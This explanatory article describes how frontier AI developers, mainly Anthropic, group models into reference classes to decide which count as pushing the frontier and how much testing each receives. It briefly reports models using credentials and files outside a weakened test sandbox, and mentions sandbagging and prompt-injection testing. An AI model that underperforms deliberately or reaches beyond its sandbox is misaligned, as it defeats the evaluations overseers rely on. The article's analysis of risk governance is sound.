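# Reference classes in frontier AI risk assessment: how developers separate models that push the frontier from the rest

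## Why developers group models for risk assessment

In AI risk assessment, a reference class is a group of models that a developer treats as alike, so that findings about some of them carry over to the others. In September 2026, Anthropic released two models three weeks apart and described them very differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes that model as the company's most capable and reports that it "advances the frontier". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the later model, reports that it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on tests of chemical and biological risk.

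Developers compare a new model with models already assessed to judge whether it goes beyond them in some ability relevant to severe harm. If the developer judges that it does, it is a frontier-pushing model. Otherwise it is an ordinary model, however good it is at commercial work. The already assessed model used for comparison is the reference model. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and Anthropic puts its ability at AI research and development "at or slightly above" that of the earlier model. If its ability is slightly above, Opus 5.5 is close to the line between an ordinary model and a frontier-pushing one.

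Developers do not always use the terms "reference class" and "frontier-pushing". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses neither, and refers instead to "similar models" and to a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks the company has already analysed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term "sub-frontier models". "Reference class" comes from statistics and forecasting, where it means the set of past cases used to estimate the odds in a new case.

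### The basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one at or near the limit of what general-purpose AI can do. Some writers define the term without mentioning that limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether frontier models could help people make weapons or break into computer systems, or could do serious damage on their own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common methods, which vary considerably in how much labour they require.

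- A relative capability assessment compares a new model's test scores with those of a model that the developer has already evaluated, and infers the relative risk. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer previously thought safe enough to release, the developer may not need to go further.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
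- In a threat simulation, novices might attempt a core sequence of steps from an attack, with and without the model, while the evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

All of these depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capabilities in a test through prompting, tools or further training.

A test result matters most when it bears on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is the ability to help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds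 "Critical Capability Levels".

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

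A safety framework is a document that ties thresholds to tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares these frameworks, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework) and Meta (the Frontier AI Framework). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. A system card reports an individual model's tests and the reasons for its release, though Ziosi and colleagues note that adoption of such documentation is uneven. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together.

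### Why not assess every model from scratch

Anthropic released at least three models and five products in the ten weeks between 1 September and 9 November 2026. Fable and Mythos 5.1 came first, then Opus 5.5, then Fable and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair, like the earlier one, as one underlying model with different safeguards. These totals exclude versions that the public never sees, such as the variants with reduced safety training that Anthropic makes for testing. They also exclude three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which it had not released when The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described them.

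This pace may not last. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic would still need to assess the models it uses internally.

Full testing is also slow. Automated benchmarks run relatively quickly, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but red teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) and trials with human participants require experts and take longer. The duration of testing is better documented than its cost. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for comprehensive testing every three months. The teams finished one round three days late, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques,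 such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, the three-month interval had pushed teams to favour frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Outside review can take longer still. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal AI research, according to The Indian Express. The investigation covered the whole company, so its length does not show how long testing one model would take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which formed part of the investigation, appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Mythos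 5.2 followed four days later. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. A quick comparison of scores would probably not have revealed that disagreement.

Qualified testers are scarce. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside bodies tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, which had also tested Mythos 5.1. Fewer still meet Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewer must have significant experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic concedes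 in version 3.4 that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

Even with unlimited testers, assessing every model from scratch would involve a lot of repetition. Large parts of a risk analysis stay the same between releases, such as how an attack might unfold or how the weights are secured. If a new model fails at the same tasks as its predecessor, developers don't need to explain again why those failures matter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of a system card, has a section titled "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning an account of what has changed since the last assessment.

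Assessing models together can also reveal what no single release shows. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company did not consider that model to have met its threshold for automated AI research. In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. An assessment of Mythos 5.2 alone could hardly have led to the second judgment.

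A company rushing to release a model would give most of the same reasons for grouping as a careful one, so the justification for each group matters a lot.

### Anthropic's sentence on grouping

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective from 24 February 2026, Anthropic undertakes to assess every model in scope in its Risk Reports, but "to avoid redundancy" it expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the sentence on grouping word for word.

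Anthropic does not define "similar" or give a test for whether a justification is appropriate. Elsewhere in the same section, it narrows the permission by promising to document evaluations and mitigations "for each in-scope model". The company therefore seems free to make one argument about risk for several models, as long as it reports the evidence for each model separately. Its footnote on what the whole industry should do is looser, and envisages a single analysis for "a broad category of models", with no new one for each release.

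In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) is more than sixty pages long. The section on "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about one of those pages.

### Two jobs for a class

Developers use a model's reference class to choose which procedure the model goes through and to draw evidence about it from similar models. They tend to conflate these two uses, which are worth distinguishing.

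Anthropic's rule for extra reports sorts models by the procedure they require. Under version 3.4, the company must publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. An earlier rule worked the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that trying to do so required more subjective judgment than it liked. It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. Such rules determine only which models get closer scrutiny and imply nothing about how dangerous the models on either side of the line are.

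A more ambitious use of grouping is to treat one model's safety as evidence about another's. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to do this with a relative capability assessment. A developer can show that a new model is broadly less capable than one already deemed safe without safeguards. Or it can show that the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and then apply similar safeguards. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 resembles the second approach. The model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic still tested Opus 5.5 across its range of evaluations and used the comparison to help interpret the results.

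Developers use a model's class to decide how much to test it and to borrow evidence from similar models. A developer that chooses the wrong class when deciding how much to test will run too few tests, but fuller testing later can correct this. A developer that borrows evidence from the wrong class may run every test it has and still be wrong about whatever the tests do not cover. The errors can also compound, because a model that gets lighter testing produces fewer results that might show it is in the wrong class.

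Models with similar abilities can behave differently, so a reference class that works for assessing capability may work poorly for predicting behaviour. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and recorded how often each used credentials or files outside it. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, although Anthropic had found the two close in both chemical-biological ability and AI research.

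### Three meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier" can refer to the best model a developer has built, the best model in the industry, or a legal category. When developers group models for risk assessment, they mostly use their own frontier, because they can carry over findings only from models that somebody has assessed, and they know their own models best.

The industry's frontier matters when a company argues that its model adds little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires both the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Lawmakers have tended to separate frontier models from others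 by the amount of computation used to train them, as California's Senate Bill 53 does.

A model can easily be at the frontier in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a company that trails its rivals trains a model far stronger than any it has made before. The model pushes that company's frontier and needs full testing at that company, even if the rest of the industry reached the same point a year ago. Whether the statute covers it depends on the computation used. A leading company, meanwhile, can release a model that beats every competitor's and still class it as ordinary, because one of its own earlier models was already as capable.

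## How a developer decides whether a model pushes the frontier

When a developer says a new model doesn't push the frontier, it is claiming that an earlier model was already at least as capable. To check this, it picks a reference model and the abilities to compare, then runs inexpensive tests on both models. It allows for error in the scores, decides whether the new model pushes the frontier, and records who decided. Anthropic's policies and system cards describe most of these steps, though not as a single procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum gives more detail on the tests.

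### Choosing the reference model

Whether a model counts as pushing the frontier depends on which models it is compared with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the reference as "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". By April 2026 the rule had changed, and Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with the models in its latest Risk Report, the most capable of which was Claude Opus 4.6.

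Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or some other public document. This pool is larger than before, so it is harder for a new model to exceed everything in it. The change matters more because the analyses are held to different standards. According to the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards, but a model it has analysed only in a system card can still be the one that later models have to exceed.

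Mythos Preview itself became a reference point within weeks. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond it. Few people outside the company had used Mythos Preview, so the comparison could draw on test results but little experience of public use.

The developer also has to decide which version of the reference model to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. It thinks this helps to explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer that used the early checkpoint as its reference would set the threshold too low and send some ordinary models for full testing. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake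 and test an early checkpoint of the new model against the finished version of the old one.

### Choosing the abilities to compare

Developers need to know whether a new model is better at the things that could lead to severe harm, which is a narrower question than whether it is better overall. The comparison can be written as a rule. Call the new model M, the reference model R, and the score of a model in risk domain d (biology, say) c_d. Then M is no riskier in capability than R only if, for every risk domain d,

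c_d(M) ≤ c_d(R) + ε_d

where ε_d is a small margin for that domain. If M exceeds R by more than the margin in even one domain, R's assessment doesn't cover it there.

An invented example shows why the rule has to be applied to each domain separately. Scores are out of 100, and the margin is 3 points in each domain.

| Domain | Reference R | New model M | Does M exceed R by more than 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
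| Biology | 60 | 72 | Yes, by 12 |
| Cybersecurity | 70 | 58 | No |
| AI research | 80 | 68 | No |
| Average | 70 | 66 | No |

M scores twelve points higher than R in biology but four points lower on average, so a developer that sorted models by their averages would class M as ordinary. M's strength in biology would still help someone trying to make a biological weapon, even though M is worse at hacking.

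Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, M's average exceeds R's only when biology gets more than half the total weight. A developer that weighted biology that heavily would probably miss a model that had improved only at cybersecurity.

An average works well enough when abilities rise together, as they often do, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 overall, but Anthropic found that both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene-synthesis companies.

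Comparing a new model with several reference models at once can also hide a new combination of abilities. Suppose one assessed model is strong in biology but poor at working unsupervised, and another is the reverse. A new model that matches the first in biology and the second in autonomy doesn't exceed the best earlier result in either domain, but nobody has assessed a model with both strengths. The developer can catch this by checking whether any single earlier model is at least as good as the new one in every domain.

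In practice, Anthropic looks at some domains separately. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares their cybersecurity skills with those of two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the new models matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card.

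### Compute and time as triggers

The easiest way to sort models is by the amount of computation used to train them, because models trained with more tend to do better. This measure doesn't account for improvements in training methods, so Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute, which counts both. A K-fold increase in effective compute means the new model improved on the relevant tasks as much as the older model would have if the developer had only multiplied its training computation by K. If a developer uses three times the computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

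The October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. It gave two ways to qualify:

- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated since the last assessment.

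A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both conditions, but neither appears in version 3.4.

The rule's fixed reference point was useful because it accounted for growth spread over several releases. If three successive releases each have 1.6 times the effective compute of the model before, none comes close to four times its immediate predecessor, but the third has about 4.1 times the effective compute of the starting model. The third release therefore triggers a new comprehensive assessment if the starting model was the last to have had one.

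Effective compute was less useful for spotting uneven progress. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. This is another average, so a jump in biology alone would count only in proportion to biology's weight. Anthropic also described the concept as fairly new and said it might replace effective compute with another measure.

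Tracking effective compute during pretraining also leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning or better tools. The six-month condition was meant to cover these. Anthropic had no metric for their effect, so it used calendar time, which counted every six months the same regardless of how much the model had improved.

Outsiders could check only the date in the trigger. They would have needed Anthropic's internal test data to check the fourfold figure.

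### Relative capability assessments

Developers now usually rely on test scores to decide whether a model pushes the frontier. The relative capability assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes often use benchmarks, standard sets of problems that a computer can usually mark. Scores on a good benchmark for this purpose correlate with broader ability and still separate strong models from weaker ones. They should also stay similar when someone rewords the questions.

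The Forum's example benchmarks, from April 2025, include LAB-Bench for practical biology research and SWE-bench for fixing real software. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, also on the list, tests knowledge that might interest people planning biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if early results come close to a level that worries them. They can also measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a scientific text, even before it can answer questions properly.

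These tests save work because the developer uses results on general tests to infer a model's ability in dangerous areas. If a new model is worse than its predecessor at scientific reasoning and problem-solving, it is probably worse at weapons work too. The Forum acknowledges that this inference can be wrong. Two models may perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area relevant to an attack, as in the invented example above.

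The comparison also has to be fair, so developers should prompt both models in the same way and test them at similar stages of development. They need to check that the test answers weren't in either model's training data. A model might score low because it can't do the task, because it refused to answer, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

In its automated biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran several snapshots from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. Taking the highest score makes a developer less likely to underestimate a new model, but the comparison with a reference model is valid only if the developer tests that model the same way.

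A model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, without scoring any better on older benchmarks. The Forum recommends that experts judge whether the new ability changes what an attacker could do. If it could help someone with laboratory work, the model might need a thorough assessment even when its general scores are below the frontier. By contrast, a longer memory for documents might be commercially valuable but add little danger.

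### Composite indices

With hundreds of benchmarks available, and with different models taking different ones, it is tempting to combine the results into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who have sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In its usual form,

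expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the AECI, in the Mythos Preview system card. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two sets share few models or benchmarks, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

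Anthropic used the index to separate two models released close together in 2026, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures. Anthropic drew a trend line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so Anthropic concluded that it did not advance the frontier.

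Anthropic designed the index to detect whether progress was speeding up. It works less well for sorting models because, as with any average, a model can gain in one dangerous area without moving the total much. Anthropic is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

A separate index for each domain would partly solve this problem. Epoch AI built one for cybersecurity, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A developer could apply the domain-by-domain rule directly to scores like these if each domain had enough good tests.

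### When tests stop telling models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In the formula above, if a is 1 and the benchmark's difficulty matches the reference model's ability, the reference model scores 50% and a model one unit more able scores 73%. On a benchmark four units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.3%, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of about one point instead of 23.

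Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and the model solved every puzzle in all ten attempts. A later model could be far better at hacking and get the same score, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

A harder test could still distinguish Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks across 250 trials. Mythos Preview could use four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

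Biology gave a similar result. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. A developer with only these results could reasonably call the models alike. Anthropic also had biologists write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with help from one model or the other. The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. The groups had only twelve and ten people, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but the two task scores gave little indication of any gap.

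Pass marks can hide differences in the same way. Anthropic had used a set of automated AI research tasks to show that models fell short of its threshold for automating research. Mythos Preview and the models just before it all passed the marks set at top human performance, so Anthropic said the tasks no longer provided such evidence. Their raw results still differed widely. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the system card, lists an average speed-up of 52 times for Mythos Preview on a task about training language models, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. On a task about speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.5.

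Saturation tends to make developers class models as ordinary, because a ceiling on scores can hide a model's improvement over its predecessor but can't create a false one. Harder tests would help, but developers keep running out of them. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was very uncertain.

### Allowing for error

Test scores vary by chance, so a small lead may mean nothing. If two models each answer about 80% of 100 questions correctly, each score has a standard error of four percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of nearly six if the errors are independent. A five-point lead could easily be luck. The margin in the domain-by-domain rule is meant to absorb such differences.

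The size of the margin should depend on what is at stake in that domain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a modest improvement may not need deeper testing when a model is far from any threshold of concern, because even a large measurement error wouldn't bring it close. Near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could be real progress towards a dangerous ability. A sensible developer would therefore shrink the margin as its models approach the threshold.

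Checking many domains makes false alarms more likely. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons between equally capable models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The developer could widen the margins or merge some of the tests, but both make a real improvement easier to miss. The Forum advises that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

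Indices also have errors. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty in its index by recalculating it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large. Anthropic also used the index to compare its recent rate of progress with the earlier rate, and found that recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it split the trend.

### What "significantly more capable" means

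Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but version 3.4 does not define the phrase. The Mythos Preview system card quotes the phrase from an earlier version and applies it to Mythos Preview without giving a cut-off. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a definition anywhere else.

The rule also doesn't specify whether a model has to be significantly more capable overall or in just one of the areas it lists for analysis, which are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. In the invented example, M would count as significantly more capable only if one area is enough. Cybersecurity isn't on the list, although Anthropic tests for it.

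A second rule, for models that Anthropic uses only internally, compares risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analysed. Risk is the more relevant comparison because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, but it is also harder to measure.

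Mythos Preview was easy to classify because it was well above the trend and outside testers found it a significant step up from earlier models in several areas. Even so, Anthropic said that its risk assessment involved judgement calls, because the model had saturated many of the most objective tests, leaving noisier evidence such as performance trends and reports from staff who had used it. A close case like Opus 5.5 is much harder to place, because the answer depends almost entirely on how large an improvement the developer takes "significantly" to mean.

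Leaving the phrase open has some merit. Anthropic's earlier numbers depended on an experimental measure and the calendar, and a fixed number can exclude a model that any expert would want to test. But a company under pressure to release can always conclude that an improvement was not significant. Anthropic could keep its discretion to test more models and still publish a minimum, such as a lead in any one domain that always triggers a full analysis. The 2024 policy also combined fixed triggers with discretion, since an officer could add to them.

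### Triggers at other companies

Other developers also rely on words like "substantial" and "material". These comparisons use the 2025 versions of their frameworks, which companies revise often.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include every frontier model planned for external release and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI therefore has to decide whether its existing safety case still covers the model, and comparing the model with an earlier one is only one way to do so.

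Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind first set numerical thresholds and later dropped them. In its first framework, from 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model externally, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

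Microsoft's February 2025 framework comes closest to describing a procedure for sorting models. The company runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models as leading indicators of frontier capabilities, and assesses any model that shows such capabilities in more depth. It repeats the benchmarks at least every six months to catch improvements made after training.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Meta therefore compares a model with the industry's frontier rather than its own.

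None of the four specifies how large an improvement has to be. Microsoft's six-month interval is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check. The European Union's Code of Practice adds its own benchmark comparison.

### Who decides, and what they record

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a model and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes what the Mythos Preview system card calls "the ultimate determination" of how the model's abilities affect the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 of the policy says only that "we determine" whether a model is significantly more capable, but it also makes the officer responsible for interpreting the policy. One employee therefore seems to make the decision, and neither the board nor any outside body has to approve it.

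The public record of the decision can be very short. The executive summary of the Opus 4.8 system card gives the conclusion in one sentence. To check it, readers have to look for the supporting scores elsewhere in the card, and there is no published cut-off to compare them with.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. The review covers procedures, not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had made a determination about a model, but judging whether it chose the right class would be out of scope.

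## Which evaluations each class of model receives

A developer that decides a model doesn't push the frontier can skip the slowest tests, mostly those that need people. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic listed its sources of evidence as automated evaluations, uplift trials (which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task), expert red teaming and third-party assessments. In the Sonnet 5 system card that June, Anthropic repeated the list but added that it may omit "high-effort forms of investigation like uplift trials" for models that don't push the frontier.

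Developers gave lighter tests to models behind the frontier before this wording came into use. In October 2025, Anthropic did so for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

### How Anthropic classed seven releases

| Model | Classification | Reference model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Well above the trend of earlier models | Opus 4.6 | Alignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
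| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Advances the frontier | All earlier Anthropic models | Below the AI research threshold; alignment risk very low |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Not a frontier model | Sonnet 4 for dangerous abilities, mainly Sonnet 4.5 for alignment | No need for the stricter safeguards applied to larger models |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Does not advance the frontier | Mythos Preview | Catastrophic risk low with current safeguards |
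| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Does not advance the frontier | Mythos 5 for AI research, Opus 4.8 for novel weapons | Below the AI research and CB-2 thresholds; alignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnets |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Not more capable than the most advanced models | Opus 5.5 | Below the AI research and CB-2 thresholds; alignment risk low |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | At or slightly above the previous frontier in AI research | Mythos 5.1 | Below the AI research and CB-2 thresholds; alignment risk low |

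In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk from misalignment) from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The rating for Sonnet 5.5 reflects that change as well as anything about the model itself. The summary at the front of Mythos 5's card gave the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

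Anthropic often uses different reference models for different questions about the same release. *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, an online summary, reports that Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 alongside Opus 4.6 as a second baseline for Mythos Preview, and compared both behaviour and ability.

Opus 5.5 is the hardest of the seven to place. In its Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) doesn't say outright whether the model advances the frontier. But it calls Mythos 5.1 "our previous frontier in this area" when discussing AI research, which implies that Opus 5.5 now sets the frontier there, if only by a little.

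Despite the doubt, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 much the same scrutiny as a frontier-pushing model. Experts red-teamed it for novel weapons work, and METR tested its ability to do AI research. The model scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, well below the 85% the company would expect from a model able to replace its research staff.

### What the lighter assessments leave out

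| Model | Main tests | Left out or shortened | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Automated biology tests, a trial with biologists, AI research tasks, capability index, separate report on alignment risk | None stated | Outside testers found a significant step up |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Biology and cyber tests, AI research tasks, alignment audit | None stated | Prompt injection attacks using a tool from Gray Swan, a security company |
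| Haiku 4.5 | Automated biology tests, software engineering, alignment audit | Human trials, expert red teaming, study of the model's internals, full welfare assessment | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark; no government testing before release |
| Opus 4.8 | Automated biology tests, AI research, capability index, alignment audit, study of the model's internals | No human trials listed for biology | UK AI Security Institute, Andon Labs, Gray Swan |
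| Sonnet 5 | Automated biology tests, five AI research tasks, alignment audit | Human trials, expert red teaming, staff survey, capability index, some alignment tests | Gray Swan |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Automated biology tests, capability index, tests of hidden sabotage, alignment audit | None stated in Anthropic's summary | None named in Anthropic's summary |
| Opus 5.5 | Automated biology tests, expert red teaming, AI research, tests of hidden sabotage | None stated | METR |

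The biggest cut is in tests with human participants. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red teaming in biology, and no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons. These tests are expensive, but they can detect differences that automated tests miss, as the trial with biologists did for Mythos Preview.

The automated tests can still be demanding. In one, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model studies RNA sequences with measured scores, then predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones to score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Sonnet 5's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of those people, but its best designs didn't reach the 75th percentile and were worse than Sonnet 4.6's.

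Anthropic also shortened Sonnet 5's AI research assessment, because the model had done worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic ran five tasks but skipped the staff survey and the capability index. The tasks could no longer show that the strongest models fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic could still use them to rank a weaker model. On a task that involved speeding up language model training, Sonnet 5 averaged a 26-fold speed-up, compared with 51-fold for Opus 4.7 and 70-fold for Mythos 5.

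Three months later Anthropic did calculate the index for Sonnet 5.5, which scored 167.93 against 169.12 for Opus 5.5. If the scale hasn't changed since Anthropic measured progress of 13.6 points a year, that gap equals about a month of progress, so an ordinary model can be very close to the frontier.

Developers reduce alignment testing less than other evaluations for models behind the frontier. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a "somewhat lighter-weight" assessment built mainly on automated methods. It reported fewer individual tests for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, reasoning that a model behind the public frontier poses "a more bounded and predictable set of risks". It still ran about 2,900 sessions in which one AI model probed Sonnet 5 for bad behaviour and another graded the results. It ran about 4,100 such sessions for Sonnet 5.5.

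A model's class matters least for everyday safety tests. Anthropic tested both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 on harmful requests, child safety, political bias and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads.

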